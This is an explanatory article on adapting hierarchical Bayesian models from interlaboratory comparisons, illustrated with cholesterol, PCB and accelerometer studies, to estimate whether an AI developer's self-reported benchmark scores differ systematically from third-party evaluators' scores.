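# Estimating an AI developer's own effect on evaluation scores with hierarchical Bayesian models from interlaboratory measurement

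## What does it mean for a laboratory, or an AI developer, to have its own effect on a measurement?

In an interlaboratory comparison, several laboratories independently measure the same thing and then compare their results, which rarely match exactly. Some of the disagreement is random. The rest arises because each laboratory has its own way of preparing samples and calibrating instruments, which makes its results consistently a little high or a little low. Metrologists, who study measurement, call this systematic part the laboratory effect, or offset, and estimate it with statistical models.

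Companies that develop AI models also publish measurements, such as scores on standard tests called benchmarks. Other organisations run the same benchmarks on the same models and sometimes get different scores. A developer may therefore have its own offset, much as a laboratory can, and the metrologists' statistical models might be able to estimate it.

### One serum, nine laboratories

In December 2012 nine national measurement institutes received vials of frozen human serum from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Each institute measured the cholesterol in two vials and reported it in milligrams per gram of serum. *CCQM-K6.2 Determination of Total Cholesterol in Human Serum* (Wise, Phinney and Duewer, 2018) gives the full results. NIST had checked that the vials were alike by analysing 15 of them in three sets of five. Within each set the values scattered by less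 than 0.8%, so any disagreement much larger than that has to come from the laboratories.

NIST's own measurement, 2.350 mg/g, equalled the median of the nine participants, and the organisers took it as the reference value. Four of the nine institutes are enough to show the pattern (all figures in mg/g):

| Institute | Vial 1 | Vial 2 | Average minus reference | 95% uncertainty of that difference |
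|---|---|---|---|---|
| LNE, France | 2.350 | 2.353 | +0.002 | 0.054 |
| UME, Turkey | 2.265 | 2.310 | −0.063 | 0.074 |
| CENAM, Mexico | 2.443 | 2.486 | +0.115 | 0.076 |
| INTI, Argentina | 1.72 | 1.71 | −0.635 | 0.181 |

The two Argentine results differ by only 0.01, and both lie 27% below the reference. The Turkish results differ by more than four times as much, yet their average agrees with the reference within its uncertainty. So close agreement between a laboratory's own repeats is poor evidence that the laboratory is right. INTI's equipment was ordinary. Five other participants also used gas chromatography with mass spectrometry, and five others also traced their calibration to the same NIST cholesterol standard. Seven of the nine institutes, all except CENAM and INTI, agreed with the reference value.

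### The vocabulary of laboratory effects

Repeatability is the closeness of results when one laboratory repeats a measurement and changes nothing. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which maintains the field's international vocabulary, defines a *repeatability condition of measurement* as one with the same procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and location, and with the repeats close together in time. Reproducibility is the closeness of results when those things change. Under JCGM's reproducibility condition, the locations, operators and measuring systems differ, and the procedures may too. ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results*, a 2023 standard, treats the two as the extremes of precision, with the least variability under repeatability conditions and the most under reproducibility conditions.

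Repeating a measurement does not average away bias, which JCGM defines as an estimate of a systematic measurement error. *Bias*, a teaching page from the French institute AgroParisTech, splits it into a part that comes from the measurement method and a part that comes from the laboratory. A comparison between laboratories can expose only the second part. If all nine institutes had used one flawed method, they would have agreed on a wrong number. A laboratory's offset is therefore its distance from the consensus value, an estimate that combines all the laboratories' results and may itself be wrong.

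The basic model in the ISO standard has three terms: a general mean, a laboratory component of bias, and an error that varies from one measurement to the next. Applied to INTI's first vial, with the reference value in place of the general mean, it gives

1.72 = 2.350 − 0.635 + 0.005.

The second vial has the same first two terms and an error of −0.005. The −0.635 is a crude estimate of the laboratory effect.

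This effect may change when the laboratory measures something else. The model in *Statistical evaluation of measurement precision in linear dose-response relationships via interlaboratory studies* (2026) gives each laboratory its own intercept and slope, so a laboratory's offset can grow or shrink with the dose. But there is some evidence that offsets carry over. In *Interlaboratory comparison of particle filtration efficiency testing equipment* (Sipkens, Perez Calderon and colleagues, 2024), 16 laboratories tested how well a fibreglass paper filters particles, first as a single layer and then in stacks of up to five. Laboratories that measured low on the single layer typically measured low on the stacks too. The stacks were all made of one material, so the result does not show how well an offset would carry over between very different objects. An AI developer's offset has to carry over in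 this way to be of much interest, because no statistical model is needed to see that two scores for one AI model differ.

Laboratories also report a standard uncertainty for each result, which is their estimate, expressed as a standard deviation, of how far off the result might be. It should cover every source of error the laboratory knows about, random or systematic. If errors follow a normal distribution, about 95% of results fall within two standard uncertainties of the truth. INTI stated a standard uncertainty of 0.12 mg/g for each vial. That was much larger than the 0.01 mg/g difference between its two results, but its error was 0.635 mg/g, more than five times the stated uncertainty.

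Such shortfalls are common. In *Dark uncertainty*, Thompson and Ellison (2011) compared standard uncertainties with the actual spread between laboratories for a range of chemical methods, and found that the stated uncertainties were generally much smaller. Their 2012 technical brief, also called *Dark uncertainty*, gives the example of a European exercise on lead in tuna. If the stated uncertainties had been correct, the laboratories' results would have had a standard deviation of 0.031 parts per million. The observed standard deviation, with outliers discounted, was 0.122. Variances add, so the unexplained part is √(0.122² − 0.031²), or about 0.118, nearly as large as the observed spread.

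This excess scatter is called dark uncertainty, by analogy with dark matter, because it can't be seen in any one laboratory's data, only by comparing results across laboratories. The usual explanation is laboratory effects. Their typical size across a group is the between-laboratory standard deviation, τ, and a rough estimate of τ for the tuna is 0.118. Some analysts used to drop outlying laboratories until the rest agreed. *Laboratory Effects Models for Interlaboratory Comparisons* (Toman and Possolo, 2009) proposed keeping every laboratory and counting the dispersion between them as part of the uncertainty.

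The term "within laboratory effect" can be confused with "within-laboratory variance". Petit, Marmin and Fischer (2025), in *Set-valued data analysis for interlaboratory comparisons*, analysed the choices of 78 operators from 26 laboratories, each of whom picked 10 of 55 points at which to test an electrical device with electrostatic discharges. Operators from the same laboratory might lean towards the same points, and Petit and colleagues call this shared bias a "within laboratory effect". "Within-laboratory variance" ordinarily means the scatter of one laboratory's results around that laboratory's own average. INTI had a very large within-laboratory effect in Petit and colleagues' sense and almost no within-laboratory variance. The term "laboratory effect" avoids the confusion.

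### Benchmarks as measurements

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a rule for marking the answers. The evaluator is whoever runs the benchmark, whether the developer, a research group, a company or a government institute. The evaluator gives the items to one checkpoint, or saved version, of a model and scores the replies. One pass through the items is a run. The usual score is accuracy, the share of items the model gets right. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) covers automated evaluations, in which software, often another language model, marks the answers.

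The harness is the software that presents the items and scores the answers. When the model works as an agent, taking many steps towards a goal, it also needs a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and instructions. The choice of harness and scaffold can change a score a great deal. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) cites two scores for LLaMA 65B, an early language model from Meta, on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects. The scores were 63.7 and 48.8, and the evaluators had used different harnesses.

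Benchmark scores also have a repeatability, because a model can answer a question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on the next. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement of statistical guidance for AI evaluation, separates this inconsistency from the variation between easy and hard questions. The models NIST tested averaged roughly 83% on each of two reasoning tasks, one about simple tables of data and one about whether arguments are logically valid. They answered individual table questions more consistently than individual logic questions, so two tasks with similar average scores can differ in repeatability.

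NIST also distinguishes accuracy on the benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. When two evaluators ask the same model the same questions, the first kind is the right one to compare, because any chance in how the benchmark's questions were selected is common to both evaluators and cannot make their results differ.

A score from the model's own developer is a first-party score, and one from anyone else is a third-party score. *Every Eval Ever*, a shared repository of results covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks as of May 2026, includes a field in its records for the evaluator's relationship to the developer. Batzner and colleagues explain that the field is there because incentives, reproducibility and trustworthiness can all differ with the source.

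The two fields line up as follows.

| Interlaboratory comparison | In the cholesterol study | In AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | Serum from one batch | Model checkpoint |
| Laboratory | National institute | Evaluator |
| Method | Extraction and mass spectrometry | Harness, and scaffold for agents |
| Replicate | Second vial | Repeated run |
| Consensus value | About 2.350 mg/g | Shared benchmark result |
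| Laboratory effect | −0.635 mg/g for INTI | Evaluator's offset, in percentage points |

Some rows fit better than others. NIST could test whether its vials were the same before mailing them, but two evaluators who name the same model may not have quite the same sample. Batzner and colleagues point out that identical weights can give different results through different hosting providers or versions of the serving software.

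The consensus value is also less well supported for AI models than it was for the serum. Epoch AI, a research group, compares developers' self-reported scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, with its own standardised runs, which it treats as a strong estimate of the models' actual accuracy. Epoch AI is therefore in the position NIST held for the serum. But a median from nine other institutes supported NIST's value, and few AI models have anything like nine independent evaluators on one benchmark.

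### A laboratory that sells the sample

The largest mismatch is in motive. A developer measures a product it made and sells, and a higher score helps sell it. Metrology laboratories normally have no such stake in the number. NIST produced the serum, supplied the reference value and went on to issue the serum as a reference material, but even it had nothing to gain from serum with more cholesterol.

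Thompson and Ellison's brief warns that customers tend to choose the laboratory that offers the smallest uncertainty at a given price, which tempts laboratories to understate theirs. This commercial pressure reduces the reported uncertainty without changing the measured value, whereas an AI developer's incentive affects the value itself, always in the same direction.

Metrologists usually assume that laboratory effects scatter around zero. *Consensus Building*, a NIST presentation (Koepke, 2019), makes it a principle that organisers should choose and characterise laboratories well enough to believe that their results centre roughly on the truth. AI developers' effects, however, might all raise scores. A consensus value based mostly on developers' own scores would then be too high, and each developer's distance from it would be small enough to hide the shared bias.

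Developers mostly report on their own models, which complicates the developer offset, the systematic difference between a developer's scores and those that other evaluators would obtain for the same models on the same benchmarks. Suppose a developer's offset is three percentage points for its own models and one point for everyone else's. The one point common to all models might come from a lenient answer-checker. The extra two points are the own-model effect. Neither part need involve dishonesty, since a developer may know which prompts and settings work best for a model it built.

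### Probability statements about an offset

Much interlaboratory analysis is classical. The organisers of the nine-institute cholesterol study, for instance, subtracted the reference value from each institute's average and combined the two uncertainties. A Bayesian model instead uses a probability distribution to describe what is known about each unknown quantity, including the offsets. The prior is this distribution before the analyst sees the data, and the posterior is the distribution afterwards. The posterior is proportional to the prior multiplied by the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data for each possible value of the unknowns. A 95% credible interval is a range that contains 95% of the posterior probability.

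Koepke works through an earlier cholesterol comparison in which seven laboratories' results ranged from 1.705 to 1.777 mg/g. The prior for the true value was so wide that it gave all plausible values about equal weight. The posterior estimate of the consensus value was 1.729 mg/g, with a 95% interval from about 1.718 to 1.740.

An offset gets an interval in the same way. If the interval for some developer ran from 0.5 to 3 percentage points, its runs would very probably score higher than other evaluators' runs. An interval from −1 to 3 would leave it uncertain whether they score higher or lower. Both conclusions depend on the model and the prior, and the prior matters most when data are scarce. For some quantities, the estimate depends on the prior no matter how much data is collected. A quantity is identifiable if enough data of the given kind would determine its value regardless of the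 prior.

Ten institutes measured the same well-mixed serum, whereas the scores for AI models come from each developer and a few outside evaluators, often with different harnesses. A hierarchical Bayesian model can separate laboratories' offsets from their common result. The question is whether such a model can show from these AI scores that one developer's runs differ systematically from other evaluators' runs of the same benchmarks, and under what conditions that developer's offset is identifiable.

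## How does a hierarchical Bayesian model separate a laboratory's offset from the common result?

In the cholesterol study, the laboratory effect of −0.635 mg/g for Argentina's INTI was the laboratory's average result minus the reference value. This subtraction is good enough for so large an offset but works less well for small ones, because the difference also contains the laboratory's random error and any error in the reference value. A hierarchical Bayesian model estimates the offsets, the consensus value and the typical size of the offsets together, so uncertainty about one widens the intervals for the others.

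### The model

Suppose laboratory i reports a result x_i with standard uncertainty u_i. The model is

x_i = μ + λ_i + ε_i, with ε_i ~ N(0, u_i²) and λ_i ~ N(0, τ²).

Here N(0, u_i²) is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance u_i². The quantity all the laboratories are trying to measure is μ, the laboratory effect is λ_i and the measurement error is ε_i. These are the three terms of the ISO model, except that the laboratory effects now have an explicit distribution, with standard deviation τ. "Hierarchical" refers to the two levels of scatter. A laboratory's results scatter around its own mean, μ + λ_i, and the laboratories' means scatter around μ.

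An analyst can't separate λ_i from ε_i using the results alone, because a larger offset and a correspondingly smaller error would give the same x_i. The *NIST Consensus Builder User's Manual* (Koepke, Lafarge and colleagues, 2020) explains that the laboratories' stated uncertainties, u_i, make the separation possible. The errors should be about as large as the u_i, so any scatter well beyond that must come from the λ_i. The separation therefore depends on accurate u_i, and if a laboratory understates its uncertainty, the analyst will mistake some of its random error for an offset.

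### One laboratory's offset

Assume for now that the analyst knows μ and τ. The prior for λ_i is N(0, τ²), and the likelihood is the normal density of x_i around μ + λ_i. Multiplying them gives the posterior, up to a constant:

p(λ_i | x_i, μ, τ) ∝ exp[−(x_i − μ − λ_i)² / 2u_i²] × exp[−λ_i² / 2τ²].

After expanding the square and dropping every term without λ_i, the exponent is

−½ [λ_i² (1/u_i² + 1/τ²) − 2λ_i (x_i − μ)/u_i²].

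A quadratic exponent like this belongs to a normal distribution. Its variance is 1/(1/u_i² + 1/τ²), and its mean is that variance times (x_i − μ)/u_i². Both simplify if B_i stands for τ²/(τ² + u_i²):

- posterior mean of λ_i = B_i (x_i − μ)
- posterior variance of λ_i = B_i u_i²

The estimated offset is the laboratory's distance from μ multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1, an adjustment called shrinkage. The factor is near 1 when the laboratory's uncertainty is much smaller than τ, and near 0 when the uncertainty is much larger.

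The same mathematics appears in meta-analysis, which combines the results of separate studies such as clinical trials. In *A Bayesian hierarchical model for meta-analysis*, Dai, Xu and Ge (2026) estimate a study's own mean (μ + λ_i here) as a weighted average of the study's result, with weight 1/u_i², and the group mean, with weight 1/τ².

### A worked example

Three laboratories report 10.0, 10.4 and 12.0, each with u = 0.5, and we assume τ = 1. Because the uncertainties are equal, the estimate of μ is the plain average, 10.8, and the laboratories differ from it by −0.8, −0.4 and +1.2. Multiplying these differences by the factor 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8 gives estimated offsets of −0.64, −0.32 and +0.96.

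With τ = 0.2, the factor is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.25), or about 0.14, and the highest laboratory's estimated offset drops from +0.96 to +0.17 for the same data. If laboratories typically differ by only 0.2, an offset of 1.2 would be six standard deviations from zero, while an error of 1.2 would be only 2.4, so most of the distance is more plausibly error.

| τ | Factor | Offset of lab at 10.0 | Offset of lab at 10.4 | Offset of lab at 12.0 | Standard uncertainty of μ |
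|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (complete pooling) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.29 |
| 0.2 | 0.14 | −0.11 | −0.06 | +0.17 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.80 | −0.64 | −0.32 | +0.96 | 0.65 |
| Unlimited (no pooling) | 1 | −0.80 | −0.40 | +1.20 | Unlimited |

Under complete pooling, the analyst assumes that the laboratories have no offsets and treats every difference between their results as error. Under no pooling, one laboratory's result carries no information about any other. Koepke and colleagues point out that a consensus value then has no meaning, because the laboratories are in effect measuring different quantities. The offsets in the no-pooling row are distances from the plain average. The rows between show partial pooling, in which the size of τ determines how much each laboratory's estimate depends on the other laboratories' results.

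### Estimating μ and τ

In practice the analyst knows neither μ nor τ. To estimate μ for a given τ, add λ_i and ε_i into a single error with variance u_i² + τ². If the prior for μ is flat, meaning that it favours no value over another, the posterior for μ is normal. Its mean is a weighted average of the results,

μ̂ = Σ w_i x_i / Σ w_i, with w_i = 1/(u_i² + τ²),

and its variance is 1/Σ w_i. This uncertainty also affects the offsets. The posterior variance of λ_i grows from B_i u_i² to B_i u_i² + B_i²/Σ w_i. For the laboratory at 12.0, with τ = 1, that is 0.2 + 0.27, a standard deviation of 0.68. Its 95% credible interval runs from about −0.4 to +2.3. A result 1.2 above the average of three laboratories, with a stated uncertainty of 0.5, is therefore not enough to establish that the laboratory's offset is positive.

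The scatter of the results carries the information about τ. Dai and colleagues derive the posterior for τ as an explicit formula, which for a flat prior on μ becomes

p(τ | data) ∝ p(τ) × √(Π w_i / Σ w_i) × exp[−½ Σ w_i (x_i − μ̂)²].

The exponential is tiny when τ is too small to account for the scatter. The square root shrinks as τ grows, which makes the results less probable when τ is much larger than the scatter requires. In the example, the three results are 4.5 times as probable with τ = 1 as with τ = 0.2, and 3.4 times as probable with τ = 1 as with τ = 3. This is weak evidence for choosing among values of τ that imply very different offsets.

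Fixing τ at its single best estimate is a shortcut that goes wrong when there are few studies, because the estimate is too uncertain to treat as known and is often exactly zero (Röver, 2017, *Bayesian random-effects meta-analysis using the bayesmeta R package*). Röver cites a survey of medical meta-analyses in the Cochrane Library in which 57% of the estimates were zero. In interlaboratory work, fixing τ at zero would set every laboratory's offset to zero.

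The Bayesian alternative is to integrate over τ, which means computing the answer for every possible τ and averaging the answers, weighted by the posterior probability of each τ. Suppose, for simplicity, that τ can only be 0.2, 1 or 3, and that the analyst considers these values equally likely beforehand. After the three results, their probabilities are 15%, 66% and 19%. The estimated offset of the highest laboratory is now +0.88, close to the +0.96 at τ = 1, but its standard deviation rises from 0.68 to 1.01, and that of μ rises from 0.65 to 0.94. Most of the increase comes from the possibility that τ is 3, in which case three laboratories provide little information about where the centre of the group is.

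With a continuous prior, the sum over three values becomes an integral over τ, which a computer can evaluate numerically. The other common approach is Markov chain Monte Carlo, in which software draws a long series of random values from the posterior. In the version Dai and colleagues describe, each cycle draws μ given the current values of everything else, then τ, then each study's mean. On three datasets from epilepsy trials, the two approaches gave nearly identical results.

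### What shrinkage gains and costs

Shrinkage biases each estimate on purpose, so it needs a justification. Consider the squared error in an estimate of λ_i when μ and τ are known. The unshrunk estimate, x_i − μ, misses by ε_i, so its average squared error is u_i². For a laboratory whose true offset is λ, the shrunk estimate has an average squared error of

B_i² u_i² + (1 − B_i)² λ².

The first term is the reduced random error, and the second is the square of the deliberate bias. Averaged over laboratories whose offsets follow N(0, τ²), their sum is B_i u_i², which is always less than u_i². With u_i = 0.5, u_i² is 0.25, and the average sum is 0.20 when τ = 1 and 0.034 when τ = 0.2.

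Dai and colleagues measured this gain in simulations. They generated data 12,800 times for nine studies with standard errors between 0.058 and 0.835, and with τ = 0.1. For the noisiest study, the typical error in estimating its mean was 0.835 using its own data alone and 0.123 using the hierarchical model. For the most precise study, the error fell only from 0.058 to 0.054. In another simulation, where τ varied between 0 and 1, the hierarchical estimate for the noisiest study had a typical error of 0.470. These results apply to data that follow the model, with normal effects and correct standard errors.

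Shrinkage lowers the average squared error across the group but raises it for laboratories with unusually large offsets. It helps a laboratory only if its true offset is smaller in size than √(2τ² + u_i²), the point at which the expected squared errors with and without shrinkage are equal. With u = 0.5 and τ = 0.2, the limit is 0.57. A laboratory with a true offset of 1.2 would on average get an estimate of 0.17, and its average squared error would be 1.07 instead of 0.25. Similarly, if an AI developer's evaluation practice were much more generous than everyone else's, the other evaluators' offsets were small and the developer's own data were noisy, the model would understate the offset that mattered most. Distributions with heavier tails than the normal reduce this problem because they shrink extreme results less.

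### Repeated measurements

When laboratory i measures the same thing n_i times, each result gets its own error:

x_ij = μ + λ_i + ε_ij, with ε_ij ~ N(0, σ_i²).

The offset has no index j because it is the same in every repeat. Averaging n_i repeats leaves it unchanged but reduces the error variance to σ_i²/n_i, so the factor becomes τ²/(τ² + σ_i²/n_i). With σ = 0.5 and τ = 0.2, the factor is 0.14 for a single measurement and 0.80 for 25. With enough repeats, we can estimate precisely how far a laboratory is from the others. But repeats can't reduce the variance of μ below τ² divided by the number of laboratories, so going below that limit requires more laboratories.

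The repeats also have to be independent. In a machine learning example where they are not, Corani, Benavoli and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling*, compare two classifiers, programs that sort examples into categories, on many data sets. They use cross-validation, which repeatedly trains the programs on part of each data set and tests them on the rest. The training parts overlap, so the test results are correlated. If each of n results has variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n, which never falls below ρσ². For ten rounds of ten-fold cross-validation, Corani and colleagues' assumptions give ρ = 0.1 and n = 100, so the variance of the average is 10.9% of σ², compared with 1% for independent results. An analyst who ignored the correlation would shrink far too little.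 Corani and colleagues also prove that shrinkage still lowers the average squared error when the results are correlated in this way.

In the filtration study, Sipkens and colleagues took each laboratory's error variance from its own repeats, as here. But they gave each laboratory a separate effect for each test, so their model had no term for an offset that persists across a laboratory's tests. Their data suggested, however, that such offsets exist.

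### From two laboratories to twelve

Metrologists at NIST developed these models over about two decades. The work began with *An Approach to Combining Results From Multiple Methods* (Levenson, Banks and colleagues, 2000), which addressed how to certify reference materials that only two, three or four laboratories or methods had measured. In its example, two laboratories measured mercury at 0.368 and 0.310 mg/kg, with standard uncertainties of 0.0081 and 0.0019.

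A standard 95% confidence interval for the average of two results uses a multiplier of 12.7, because two results give a very poor estimate of the spread between laboratories. Here the interval is 0.339 ± 0.37 mg/kg, which includes negative concentrations. Levenson and colleagues made up for the lack of data by explicitly assuming that the true value was equally likely to be anywhere between the two results. The results differ by 0.058 mg/kg, so this uniform distribution has a standard deviation of 0.058/√12, or 0.017 mg/kg. Adding the laboratories' own uncertainties hardly changes this, and the final 95% interval is 0.339 ± 0.036 mg/kg.

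In an appendix, Levenson and colleagues give a Bayesian version that reverses the usual hierarchy. They describe where the true value might lie given the laboratories' means, rather than how those means scatter around the true value. They chose this direction because the usual one would have brought back the huge interval. As a result, the method cannot identify which laboratory is off. The same difficulty arises when an AI model has one score from its developer and one from an outside evaluator. The two scores show how far apart the evaluators are, but other information is needed to tell which is nearer the truth.

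*Bayesian Approach to Assessing Uncertainty and Calculating a Reference Value* (Toman, 2005) works in the usual direction and with more laboratories, using twelve national institutes' measurements of the charge that an accelerometer produces for a given acceleration. Its model has separate levels for the scatter of an institute's repeats, the institute's other stated uncertainties and the laboratory effects. More repeats reduce only the uncertainty from scatter. For one institute, in units of 10⁻⁵ pC/(m/s²), scatter contributed an uncertainty of 3.6 and the other sources contributed 19, so unlimited repeats would have cut its total uncertainty only from 19.3 to 19.

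In the same units, a model without laboratory effects gave a consensus value of 12,892 with a standard uncertainty of 12.8. Adding these effects changed the value only to 12,894 but raised the uncertainty to 16.7. Toman's estimate of the between-laboratory standard deviation, which is the typical size of a laboratory's offset, was 19. Even with twelve laboratories, its 95% interval ran from 0.8 to 59, a factor of about 70.

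### PCB 28 and the NIST Consensus Builder

Toman and Possolo illustrated their 2009 laboratory effects model with CCQM-K25, a comparison in which laboratories measured five polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), a class of industrial pollutants, in sediment. National institutes use key comparisons like this one to establish how far their measurements agree. Toman and Possolo later worked with Koepke and Lafarge on the NIST Consensus Builder, a free web application for combining laboratories' results. Its manual uses one compound from CCQM-K25, PCB 28, as the main example.

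The six institutes' values in the example have a standard deviation of 1.48 ng/g, nearly three times the median stated uncertainty of 0.545 ng/g, so there is a good deal of dark uncertainty. The last two columns below apply the formulas for B_i and λ_i with the manual's estimates, μ = 33.6 and τ = 1.68. All values except the factor are in ng/g.

| Institute | Result | Stated uncertainty | Distance from 33.6 | Factor | Estimated offset |
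|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRMM, Belgium | 34.30 | 1.03 | +0.70 | 0.73 | +0.51 |
| KRISS, South Korea | 32.90 | 0.69 | −0.70 | 0.86 | −0.60 |
| NARL, Australia | 34.53 | 0.83 | +0.93 | 0.80 | +0.75 |
| NIST, United States | 32.42 | 0.29 | −1.18 | 0.97 | −1.15 |
| NMIJ, Japan | 31.90 | 0.40 | −1.70 | 0.95 | −1.61 |
| NRC, Canada | 35.80 | 0.38 | +2.20 | 0.95 | +2.09 |

IRMM and KRISS are equally far from the consensus value, but IRMM's estimate shrinks more because its stated uncertainty is larger. Overall, the estimates shrink little because τ is large compared with most of the uncertainties.

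The Consensus Builder offers three methods, and they give the same consensus value.

| Method | Consensus value (ng/g) | Standard uncertainty | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DerSimonian–Laird | 33.6 | 0.77 | 32.0 to 35.2 |
| Hierarchical Bayes | 33.6 | 0.79 | 32.0 to 35.2 |
| Linear pool | 33.6 | 1.55 | 31.4 to 36.3 |

**DerSimonian–Laird** is the classical method for the same random-effects model, and the most widely used one in medical meta-analysis. It begins with the average of the results weighted by 1/u_i², which is 33.30 for PCB 28. It then computes Q, the sum of the squared distances from that average, each divided by u_i². If the laboratories had no offsets and their stated uncertainties were right, Q would be about n − 1, where n is the number of laboratories. Here n − 1 is 5 and Q is 68. The excess gives the estimate of τ:

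τ² = (Q − n + 1) / (Σ u_i⁻² − Σ u_i⁻⁴ / Σ u_i⁻²), or zero if this is negative.

For PCB 28 it gives τ = 1.71. The final consensus value weights each laboratory by 1/(u_i² + τ²), which makes the weights much more even. NIST, with the smallest stated uncertainty, has 40% of the weight in the first average and 18% in the final one.

The simplest formula for the uncertainty, 1/√Σ w_i, treats τ as known exactly and gives 0.75. The 0.77 comes from a bootstrap, in which the software repeatedly draws a plausible τ, simulates six new results and recomputes the consensus value, then measures how much that value varies across the repetitions.

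**The hierarchical Bayesian method** integrates over τ, using a weakly informative prior whose default median is based on the spread of the results. It can also allow for error in the stated uncertainties. For example, NIST's stated uncertainty of 0.29 has only 2 degrees of freedom, the number three repeated measurements would give, so the true uncertainty could be much larger.

**The linear pool** has no laboratory effects. Each laboratory contributes a probability distribution centred on its own result, and the method mixes the six, as if drawing a laboratory at random and then a value from its distribution. The variance of the mixture is roughly the average of the u_i² plus the spread of the results. The linear pool's uncertainty is about twice as large as that of the other two methods because this variance doesn't fall as more laboratories join, whereas the other two estimate the centre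 of the group more precisely with each new laboratory.

Koepke and colleagues recommend the Bayesian method especially when there are fewer than ten laboratories, but warn that the prior is then likely to be influential. They consider DerSimonian–Laird most appropriate for ten or more. They write that running all three methods and keeping the answer one likes best would be "statistical malpractice".

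### Degrees of equivalence

Key comparisons report a laboratory's distance from the group as a degree of equivalence, which consists of the difference D_i = x_i − μ̂ and its 95% uncertainty. The last two columns of the cholesterol table have this form. A degree of equivalence can also describe a pair of laboratories, using the difference between their values of D. D_i is not shrunk, unlike the estimated offset, so NRC's D_i is +2.20 ng/g while its estimated offset is +2.09 ng/g.

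The uncertainties differ much more. In the Consensus Builder's Bayesian method, the 95% uncertainty of D_i includes τ, because D_i is meant to flag results outside the range that the model allows for a laboratory in the group. For NRC, combining the uncertainty of μ, τ and NRC's own uncertainty gives √(0.79² + 1.68² + 0.38²), or 1.9, and doubling it gives about 3.8. NRC's difference of 2.2 is well within that. An approximate 95% interval for NRC's offset, from the formula for the posterior variance, is +0.5 to +3.7. So NRC probably measures high, but laboratories in this group commonly differ by that much. For an AI developer, the interval for the offset shows whether its runs score higher than other evaluators' runs, and the degree of equivalence shows whether the difference is unusual among evaluators.

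A laboratory's own result also pulls the consensus value towards itself, which makes D_i too small. Koepke and colleagues therefore offer a leave-one-out version, which compares each laboratory with the consensus of the others. Without NRC, the DerSimonian–Laird formulas give a consensus value of 32.9, and NRC's difference from the consensus grows from 2.2 to 2.9. The estimated between-laboratory standard deviation, τ, falls by more than half, to 0.73. With so few laboratories, one of them can largely determine the consensus it is compared with.

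### The assumption that effects centre on zero

The distribution N(0, τ²) has a mean of zero, so the model assumes that laboratories as a group are neither high nor low. This assumption can't be checked from the data, because adding 2 to every λ_i and subtracting 2 from μ would leave every predicted result unchanged. Only the prior makes one version more probable than the other. With a flat prior on μ, the estimated offsets always sum to zero, as they do in both examples above, apart from rounding. If all three laboratories in the worked example had read 2 units too high, the true value would be 8.8, but the model would still give 10.8 and the same three offsets. A consensus of AI developers' own scores could hide a shared bias in the same way.

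Koepke and colleagues give vitamin D tests as a real case. Some of these tests capture the vitamin with antibodies and can read persistently high or low depending on the antibody. The method of Levenson and colleagues relies on a similar assumption, that the true value lies between the laboratories' results. The systematic laboratory-effects model in *Statistical Interpretation of Key Comparison Reference Value and Degrees of Equivalence* also assumes this.

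One precaution is to choose methods that are unlikely to share a bias. Levenson and colleagues describe a case with four methods, three of them versions of gas chromatography. They suggest merging those three into one result before combining it with the fourth, because related methods don't count as independent evidence. Another precaution is to take the reference value from outside the group. In CCQM-K1, a comparison of gas mixtures, the laboratory that prepared the mixtures determined their composition by weighing the gases. The participants' differences from that value did not have to sum to zero, so the comparison could reveal a bias common to all of them.

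## How do metrologists decide that a laboratory effect is real?

The hierarchical model estimates an offset for every laboratory, even one that has no real offset, so metrologists need a further step to decide which offsets are real. They use several methods, which can give different answers for the same data.

### When the results are choices

Petit and colleagues analysed a comparison in which many of the laboratories had several operators, so it could show whether operators in the same laboratory share a bias. Working from the same photographs, each of the 78 operators chose ten points on an infrared grain analyser. Nobody can average 78 sets of points, so Petit and colleagues built a model that uses a set of ten points in place of the consensus value.

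In this model, the probability of a choice is proportional to u^k, where k is the number of chosen points outside a central set and u lies between 0 and 1. If u is 0.1, each point outside the central set makes a choice ten times less probable. At u = 0 everyone chooses the central set, and at u = 1 all choices are equally probable.

The model uses this distribution at two levels. Each laboratory has its own set, which varies around the consensus set with a single u shared by all laboratories. The operators' choices vary around their laboratory's set, with a separate u_i for each laboratory. So u has the same role as τ, and u_i describes the scatter within a laboratory. The laboratory effect is the difference between the laboratory's set and the consensus set.

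Petit and colleagues used a Bayes factor to compare this model with a simpler one that pools all 78 operators around a single set. A Bayes factor is the probability of the data under one model divided by their probability under the other, each averaged over the model's prior. It came to about 6 × 10²⁶ in favour of laboratory effects, which outweighs any reasonable prior doubt. However, the larger model also lets some laboratories be more consistent than others, so some of this evidence may be for differences in consistency rather than for offsets. The posterior for u is more direct evidence of offsets, because u would be 0 if no laboratory had one, and 99% of its posterior probability lies between 0.01 and 0.03. By the model's formula, a u in this range means that a laboratory's own set differs from the consensus set by about two or three points on average.

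Allowing for laboratory effects also changed the consensus. The leading candidates for the consensus set share eight points and differ only in the other two.

| Other two points | Probability, all operators pooled | Probability, with laboratory effects |
|---|---|---|
| 24 and 44 | 87.2% | 4.6% |
| 8 and 44 | 11.3% | 58.1% |
| 44 and 45 | Under 1% | 36.5% |
| 8 and 24 | 1.5% | 0.8% |

Most operators at laboratories 10 and 25 chose point 24. The pooled model counts each of their choices as independent evidence. In a model that allows for a shared tendency within each laboratory, their agreement is mostly evidence about their laboratories. Fewer operators overall chose points 8 and 45, but those points were more popular at laboratories close to the consensus.

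Identifying a particular laboratory as biased is harder. For each laboratory, Petit and colleagues calculated the probability that a laboratory from this group would have a set at least as far from the consensus as its own. Since nobody observes either set directly, this probability is uncertain. Its posterior median was just under 5% for laboratory 10 and under 0.1% for laboratory 25. In both laboratories, the operators made similar unusual choices, which is consistent with a shared bias, but a few operators can also make the same mistake by chance. This possibility raises the posterior means well above the medians, so the conclusion depends on which one the analyst uses.

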